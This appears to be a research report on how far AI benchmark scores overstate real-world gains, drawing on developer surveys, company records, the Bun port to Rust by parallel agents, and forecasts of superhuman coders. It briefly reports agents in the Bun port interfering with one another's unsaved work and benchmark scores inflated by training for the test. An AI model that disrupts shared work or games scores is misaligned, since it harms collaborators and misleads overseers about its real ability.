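Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. Without AI, they would have skipped it. The work is much faster, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard isn't important to the project.

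Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in the first trial misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial or because they gave it too much weight. Only about 2% of those contacted by email responded, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

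### A company that asked for twice the output

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover people who would never join a trial and don't depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

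The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate was that using AI increased output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

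Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and a further increase of about 31% was associated with months of continued use, for a combined gain of about 46%. Early trials may therefore miss most of the benefit. But the 31% figure is less certain, because productive developers also use AI more. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting AI between 14% and 42%, and the lower estimates were not statistically significant.

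Developers can game a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so the researchers checked for this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share of new features and bug fixes rose. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make gaming less likely, but they can't show whether customers needed the extra features.

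The results also fit METR's first trial better once they are split by the age of the code repository. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI, had many new repositories and could afford the bills. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

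### Where the gain goes

More code is useful only if the rest of the process can handle it. A team might write 10 pull requests a day and have time to review 12. If AI doubles the number written to 20, the team can merge only 12, so its output rises by 20% and 8 pull requests are added to the queue every day. To merge more, the team can hire reviewers, review less carefully or hand some of the reviewing to AI.

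At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging.

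This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only detect problems that appear within days or weeks. They would miss code that works today but becomes hard to maintain in two years, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches for this sort of reason.

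In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI from the first line of code to the finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work independently and return a finished pull request. Developers made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes) with autocomplete alone, 140% more once they also had the first kind of agent, and 180% more with all three tools.

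The further the researchers looked along the production process, the smaller the effect became:

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level, with all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as review or coordination. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

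*G* = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on its input, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more input can make up for limited human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which means that extra input is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is one half, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Each further stage shrinks the gain again, so a tool that helps a little with releases could raise final output more than one that helps a lot with writing code.

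The real loss may be smaller than it appears in the table. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, so 17 times as many lines isn't 17 times as much work. Releases may also contain more than they used to, which a simple count would miss. The researchers derived σ from the shrinking pattern itself, so the good fit isn't independent proof that human bottlenecks cause the pattern. The model also holds human effort fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

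As a separate check on whether people use the additional software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps became more common on most of them from mid-2025, with a sharp rise at Apple and Chrome. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

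Even if a coding model were as capable as its benchmark score suggests, it would increase releases only modestly if people had to review everything it wrote. A small effect on a firm's output is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks overstate what models can do, but good evidence against predicting economic effects directly from the scores. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the researchers expect better AI to take on some of the later stages, which could ease such bottlenecks.

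### A large program translated in 11 days

One project in May 2026 shows how much a developer can gain when review is less of an obstacle. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner had an early version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Zig requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

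He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. For the full translation, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Two more copies checked each piece of code. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. In one case, they noticed that the program would free the same piece of memory twice, an error that Rust had not caught.

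Within about two minutes, the agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to forbid certain commands. None of the first full draft worked. It produced about 16,000 error messages, which the agents went through in roughly 12 hours, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Getting all of Bun's existing tests to pass took several more days.

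Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At roughly 230 working days each, this would make the port about 60 times faster in human time. The computing would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner is not neutral, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and nobody ran the human version for comparison. Some outside evidence does suggest that the port works. In July, Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. He concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices. On July 19, he noted that Bun's other users could get it only as a test version.

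Several things made this task unusually suitable for AI. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, so nobody had to decide what to build. Bun's test suite, with about a million checks, was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The agents could use these tests to check their own code, and Sumner could merge more than a million new lines without reading them first. Most of the files could also be translated in parallel.

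The person in charge mattered too. Sumner had written the first version himself, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process whenever it went wrong. Gergely says repeating the feat would take a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on computing. A company with an old program, few tests and no one left who understands it would be in a much worse position, even with the same model.

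Sumner says he would never have attempted the port without AI, because a year without new features or fixes was unacceptable. He would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The port's value therefore lies in the crashes and memory leaks it prevents, and the three years of engineering work it replaced are a poor measure of that value.

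## How large do experts think the gap is?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) remarked in passing that AI experts seem to disagree substantially about the size of the gap between benchmarks and real-world tasks, but they gave no figures. A brief search found no survey that asked experts directly how large the gap is.

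A survey asking experts how large the gap is would be hard to write. Experts would have to guess whether "the gap" meant accepted work, uplift or economic output, and whether to answer in points, as a ratio or in months, so two people who agreed about everything else could give very different numbers. The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have estimated how much of their work an AI could take over if it passed certain tests, forecasters have estimated how long it would take to get from a high score to a working replacement, and we can now check some older forecasts against what happened.

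### What AI researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. He described two tasks from tests that evaluators were then developing, and asked how much it would matter if an AI agent could do that kind of work. One task was to replace a language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another, with a version that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure the result. The other was to find a bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought an agent that could do one or both kinds of work would have a substantial effect, such as automating half or more of their working hours.

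The individual answers varied widely. Two researchers imagined an agent that passed the same test and could run well-defined experiments. One thought it would automate 60% of his or her time, and the other expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If nothing else held up the work, saving 60% of the hours would let a researcher finish projects 2.5 times as fast, while saving three days out of 60 would speed them up by about 5%.

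Hours may also be the wrong measure. Six of the researchers stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a great deal to a project, though these steps seem to take little time. An agent could therefore do most of the hours of work without affecting the decisions that determine whether the project is worth doing.

The two researchers who were most pessimistic about automation also doubted that passing the tests would speed up research much. Owen points out that they may have expected AI to improve as quickly as the others did but thought the improvements would be less useful. One argued that writing the code yourself is part of the research, because when something later goes wrong, you have to know which decisions you made. Another participant said that when an agent reports a failed experiment, somebody has to find out whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake.

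Eight people can't represent the field, and the models they knew are long out of date, but we can compare their expectations with what has happened since. The two most optimistic participants predicted that within five years, agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description. Two years later, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did all the engineering for two research projects. All eight had expected AI to have more trouble forming hypotheses and interpreting results, and the agents' papers did fail largely because of poor judgement about both.

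### What would change forecasters' minds

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people METR calls experts, who had experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

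METR defined progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The pace of progress would count as having tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

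The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the difference shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Evidence from realistic, month-long work would apparently settle most of their disagreement about faster progress. Oddly, the experts' median barely moved. They may have already expected such systems, or thought that other things, such as a shortage of computing power, would still limit progress.

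By contrast, neither group thought it would learn much from a model beating people on RE-Bench, METR's own benchmark of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this by 2027. One thought that developers would end up training for the test, even unintentionally, and that scores could rise without much transfer to other work. Another noted that the benchmark doesn't capture novelty or open-ended planning well.

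The groups were much further apart on what faster AI progress would do to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, at least a 36-fold difference. The groups still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold.

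Part of this disagreement may come from the wording. According to METR, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The superforecasters also expected that physical and technical barriers would slow the effects and that people would intervene. METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small, the experts weren't typical of the field, and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

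### Putting a price on the gap

The most detailed published estimate comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Timelines Forecast* predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and that runs efficiently enough for 5% of the company's computing budget to support 30 copies per engineer.

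In one of their two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", they first predict when models will saturate RE-Bench. They then list what the benchmark leaves out, estimate how long AI developers will need to make models able to handle each item, and add up the times. In effect, they measure the benchmark gap as a delay.

On RE-Bench, the model's starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. The median person scores 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly the average they would expect from the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. The table shows how many months they expected each remaining step to take, alongside estimates by professional forecasters from FutureSearch. All the figures are medians and assume that AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace.

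| What RE-Bench leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

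(Adding the medians slightly understates the median total, because each estimate has a long tail of much higher values.)

Lifland's 18-month estimate for longer tasks shows how such figures are calculated. The midpoints of his ranges imply that a model that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours and would need a horizon of about 89 hours to pass the first milestone. That 33-fold increase is about five doublings, which would take about 15 months at his median of three months per doubling. His 18-month estimate came from a simulation that also allowed for the trend to speed up or slow down.

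### Where the forecasters part ways

The FutureSearch forecasters' total is more than twice Jurkovic's, even though they expected the shortest wait for longer tasks. Their estimates were longer in every other row. The largest difference, 15.3 months, is for feedback. In RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time, while a researcher at work may not know for weeks whether an idea was good.

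Lifland began with a range of 1 to 18 months for the loss of the scoring tool. He multiplied this by a factor of 2 to 10, because a missing score is only part of what makes a vague assignment difficult. He then kept 10% to 50% of the result, since an agent that could already finish huge coding projects would have had to cope with poor feedback along the way. Multiplying the midpoints gives about four months. He settled on a median of six months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. He intuitively expected the remaining step to be easy, but he had often been surprised by how fast AI improved on easily graded tasks and how little this affected real work.

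Jurkovic looked at METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks. On messier tasks that take people less than an hour, the best model in early 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time. Models had passed that rate on tidier tasks about 15 months earlier. For tasks of more than an hour, the lag was about seven months. These lags come close to measuring part of the gap directly, though his method of estimating them from a few models is rough. His median of three months is lower than either lag, partly because he expected models that could handle very long tasks to have already closed around half of the gap.

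The FutureSearch forecasters pointed out that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. A substantial part of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and seeing what happened, which is much harder without a score. They also argued that an agent in a real company would have to work out the ever-changing wishes of dozens of colleagues.

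The FutureSearch forecasters also disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about large codebases. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code, while the milestone for large codebases involves changing more than 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000. Lifland thought this would be fairly easy for an agent that could already handle month-long projects. The FutureSearch forecasters thought an agent might need to understand a million lines, and that developers might struggle to produce artificial training data that complex.

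All these differences are small next to the forecasters' uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range for longer tasks alone runs from 2 to 144 months, which is more than three times as wide as the 42 months between the highest and lowest totals.

### From months to dates

The forecasters expected to cover these months of progress in less calendar time, because better AI would speed up the research. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to calculate the speed of algorithmic progress as

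*m* = 1 + (*m*₀ − 1) × ((*m*₁ − 1)/(*m*₀ − 1))^*f*

where *m*₀ is the speed at the start relative to research without this help, *m*₁ is the speed once superhuman coders arrive, and *f* is the share of the gap that developers have crossed. In their example, *m*₀ is 1.1 and *m*₁ is 8.5, so halfway across the gap, progress is 1.87 times as fast. In December 2025, they disclosed a bug in their code that would have made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had shifted the model's median date by about nine months.

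With the bug, the method gave median dates of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland moved his median to 2030 a month after publication, mainly because he changed how the model treated diminishing returns to research effort. He later found an error in his reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have raised his estimate for that row from about seven months to between eight and 23 months, depending on which data he used. The method's main advantage is that it shows its assumptions clearly enough for the forecasters and others to find such mistakes.

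Their second method extends METR's time horizon trend and accounts for the gap by raising the horizon required. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, but ten years on METR's tasks. That 20-fold difference equals 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his median of 4.5 months per doubling. Only part of the difference reflects what METR's tasks leave out. The rest arises because the people who set the human times weren't always experts and usually didn't know the code. In one comparison, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code.

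Jurkovic required a time horizon of only 1.5 months on METR's tasks. He noted that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could handle a ten-year project. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, going from his requirement to Lifland's would take more than two years. Yet both got a median of 2027 from this method, because their simulations gave a large weight to scenarios in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

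### Are the gaps the right ones?

FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* roughly accepts the forecast for RE-Bench saturation and says the main disagreement is about what happens afterwards. It also warns that METR's tasks compare AI with competent people, whereas a superhuman coder has to beat the best engineer at a leading AI company.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a more basic objection. It holds that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps whenever AI closes the known ones. One participant replies that with most earlier benchmarks, it was clearer from the start that solving them would be nowhere near enough, but concedes that some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

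The forecasters left room for surprises in the "everything else" row, which accounts for 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. If the objection is right, this row should be much larger, but no one can calculate its size because there is no data on undiscovered gaps. The row is probably the weakest part of all three estimates.

So far, progress has been somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the scenario's authors reviewed their own predictions and found progress to be about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted, a rate at which two years of the scenario would take 27 to 34 months. Their review covers the scenario as a whole, so it doesn't show whether their estimates for the individual gaps were right. No benchmarks could have tested those estimates when they were published.

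### How good were earlier forecasts?

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited readers to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the organisers. Most of the 421 participants said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group would probably be more inclined than most to think that high scores would quickly lead to large effects.

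| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
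| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The participants predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench. Some of the increases they had to predict were smaller than they look, because OpenAI's o3 soon raised the starting score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Their main overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks explained why the score fell short of their forecast, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's audit implies a higher rate, which suggests that flawed tasks explain some of the shortfall.

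If the participants had underestimated the gap, their forecasts should have been about right for scores and too high for real-world effects. Their forecast for public concern fits this pattern, but their revenue forecast was far too low. Some of that error came from the starting figure, which used an old number for OpenAI. Even from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion, however, revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, while many participants seem to have assumed it would double or triple.

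Revenue shows that customers find the models worth paying for, but a model can be worth paying for without doing a job as well as its scores suggest. A company might sensibly spend $5,000 a year on a tool that makes a $200,000 engineer 5% more productive. Millions of such purchases would bring in a lot of revenue, even though each user became only slightly more productive.

The participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many had doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expertise. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what its models could do, so it is weaker evidence about real-world effects than the revenue figures.

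People with more mainstream views have tended to underestimate benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions made in late 2025 by a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

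That looks like an error of about five years, but a reader pointed out below the article that the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The reader added that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI could solve. The result is more persuasive because the Forecasting Research Institute had found the same kind of underestimate on three other benchmarks.

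Neither track record measures the gap itself, because an expert might predict benchmark scores badly and still be right about what a given score means for a company. Epoch AI found that participants who expected machines to overtake people by 2030 predicted higher scores but weren't significantly more or less accurate than the rest. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

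### What is a high score worth?

People can have long timelines for AI without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that transformative AI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress reflects progress towards AI that can replace people. If Erdil is right, models could saturate one benchmark after another without shortening his timeline much.

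The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results largely support him, with revenue as a possible exception.

People within Epoch AI also disagree. In February 2026, the institute's newsletter called trying to predict job automation with complex benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, one of its benchmark builders, made a similar complaint about GDPval. He said that its designers had presented it as something like a leading indicator of automation, but that it didn't seem to match productivity statistics.

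Greg Burnham, the institute's head of benchmarking, replied that people should distinguish between a benchmark's core goal and its stretch goal. GDPval's core goal is to show whether AI can take over self-contained tasks in many kinds of office work. Burnham thought it had done this well, since models had become much better over the past year at writing the sort of report that would take him less than a day. Showing whether AI can automate whole occupations was at most a stretch goal, and he thought it would have been foolish to expect that of such a test.

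He borrowed a comparison from his colleague Florian Brand, who likens GDPval's tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature to a program. AI can now do much of that work, and software engineers spend more of their day delegating and checking, but they still have jobs. On this view, a high score on GDPval would mean other office workers should expect a similar change.

Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks weren't doomed, but he took the gap more seriously than Burnham did. He saw a recurring pattern in which people design a test to capture some broad ability, AI does very well on it, and the practical benefits fall short. He expected this pattern to continue, even with better benchmarks.

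Burnham answered that people had always expected too much of benchmarks. Around 2019, when he wrote a paper criticising them, it wasn't clear that they correlated with anything. He also argued that benchmark progress has coincided with enormous investment and growing revenue, so the people who took that progress as a sign of something important were broadly right.

His argument is strong against anyone who thinks benchmarks are meaningless, but weaker against Adamczewski, who accepts that scores are informative and asks how much to discount them. Even someone who works with the models every day may not know the right discount from experience. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled his own speed in building benchmarks, but he was very unsure because METR's research had shown how badly people estimate such speedups.

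### Facts, definitions and forecasts

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish. Jurkovic used a handful of old models to estimate how much worse models perform when they have no score to check, but an evaluator could measure this by running the same tasks with and without the scoring tool. The result would bear directly on the row where the forecasters differ most. Experiments could also show whether training on easily graded tasks helps with vaguer ones, although developers would have to reveal more about what they train on.

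Other disagreements are about definitions. Lifland and Jurkovic set a very high standard by requiring a superhuman coder to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Someone who only wanted AI to match human engineers in cost and speed could leave out that row of the table, which would lower the totals to 35.6 months for Lifland, 26.6 for Jurkovic and 61.1 for FutureSearch. The highest total would still be more than twice the lowest, so a better definition wouldn't make the forecasters agree. In the METR pilot, a clearer statement of what a threefold acceleration implies might have helped more.

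The rest of the disagreement is about forecasts, which people can reasonably differ on even if they accept the same facts and definitions. Lifland and Jurkovic both expected skills to carry over from checkable tasks to vaguer ones, but their estimates of how long the feedback gap would last differed by a factor of two. Month-long, open-ended research tests could narrow the disagreement about AI progress within a few years, if the pilot's participants would change their minds as they predicted. Such tests would do much less to settle disagreement about what happens to the rest of society, because the superforecasters' doubts are mostly about physical limits and how people would respond.

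## Is the gap closing, constant or growing?

The forecasters who expressed the gap in months of progress were estimating its size in early 2025. To use their estimates now, a reader also needs to know whether the gap has changed since then. If the gap is constant, it delays the effects of AI by a fixed period, which a forecaster can add to a benchmark trend. If it is growing, the delay gets longer every year. If it is closing, real-world performance is improving faster than the benchmarks suggest.

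### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose that real tasks cut a model's time horizon to a fixed fraction *c* of its benchmark value, and that horizons double every *T* months. Real performance then lags behind the benchmark by

*L* = *T* × log₂(1/*c*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up for the loss, and each doubling takes *T* months. For a tenfold gap, *c* is 0.1 and 3.3 doublings are needed. At four months per doubling, the lag is about 13 months.

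In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) gives METR's 50% horizons as about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. If GPT-5.2's horizon on real work were 90% shorter, it would be about 36 minutes, close to o1's horizon on METR's tasks a year earlier.

When progress speeds up, real-world performance lags benchmark performance by fewer months, even if the ratio between them stays the same. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 13 months instead of 23.

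The ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real one changes only if the two double at different speeds. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the real horizon doubles every six months, it grows fourfold, so the ratio doubles every year. The table compares this growing gap with a constant one and a closing one. Each cell gives the ratio, with the lag in brackets.

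| | Real horizon doubles every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 (13 months) | 10 (13 months) | 10 (13 months) |
| After 1 year | 20 (17 months) | 10 (13 months) | 5 (9 months) |
| After 2 years | 40 (21 months) | 10 (13 months) | 2.5 (5 months) |
| After 3 years | 80 (25 months) | 10 (13 months) | 1.25 (1 month) |

For long-range forecasts, the speed of doubling matters much more than the starting ratio. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, models would reach one working month in about 4.8 years. Halving the estimate of o1's true horizon would add only 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the time each doubling takes would add another 4.8 years.

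The formula treats every doubling as equally hard, which is probably wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same ratio could mean a short delay at one level of ability and a long one at another.

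### Barak's "messiness tax"

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a case for a constant gap in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. He distinguishes factors that shift the whole trend line up or down from factors that change its slope. For example, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 26 minutes, but 80% horizons double about as often as 50% horizons do. Barak thinks messiness may work the same way. Real tasks have vaguer instructions, need more context and are harder to judge, which shortens models' horizons. He suggests that this "messiness tax" may be a constant fraction of the horizon, whatever the model's ability.

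Barak is sure that the tax is significant. He isn't convinced that messiness affects the slope, but he regards that question as open. His main evidence from outside the laboratory is the rapid growth in people's use of AI. This suggests that models are becoming more useful, but it would probably also happen if the gap were growing, since the real horizon grows fourfold every year even in the least favourable column of the table.

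Barak assumes, very roughly, that the share of an occupation's tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, though he says this isn't really justified. Each doubling of the real horizon would then halve the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubled every six months, AI would go from being able to do half of the tasks to 97% in two years. A fixed tax would delay the start of this change but wouldn't make it take longer. If the real horizon instead doubled every nine months, the change would take three years. Barak also points out that automation has advanced slowly and steadily over the past 80 years.

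We can at least check his comparison with success rates. METR's 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By the end of that year, the ratio seemed to have roughly doubled. It was almost 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But in March, METR (2026) warned that errors in the human task times probably push the leading models' 50% horizons up and their 80% horizons down. Its very uncertain corrections would lower the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, bringing the ratio for Opus 4.5 back to about six. Measurement error can therefore make a constant ratio appear to grow, and the same could easily happen with the effect of messiness.

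### METR's messier tasks

METR's 2025 paper contains the most direct test of whether messiness changes the slope. Two contractors and a researcher checked each of METR's longer tasks for 16 features that the team expected to occur in real work and to cause trouble for models. Each task got one point per feature.

A task could gain points if the agent had no way to check an answer before submitting it or didn't know exactly what would count as success. It could also gain points if mistakes mattered more, because the task used up a limited resource or the agent couldn't undo an error. Other features included an environment that changed while the agent was working, an opponent that exploited weak play, real-time coordination with others, novelty, and the need to look for missing information.

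Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict, and each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1%. But performance improved at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This is the pattern we would expect if messiness lowered success rates by a constant amount.

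The main weakness of this result is that even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Programs also graded the work on these tasks, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out. If training on checkable tasks transfers poorly to other work, the gap could therefore grow without showing up in METR's data.

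METR's researchers also chose the features partly because they expected them to hinder the models of the time, so the 8.1% may overstate the effect of messiness in general. Their intuition wasn't always reliable. In one experiment, they scrambled the file names in a search task and made the instructions less specific. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, didn't find them because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

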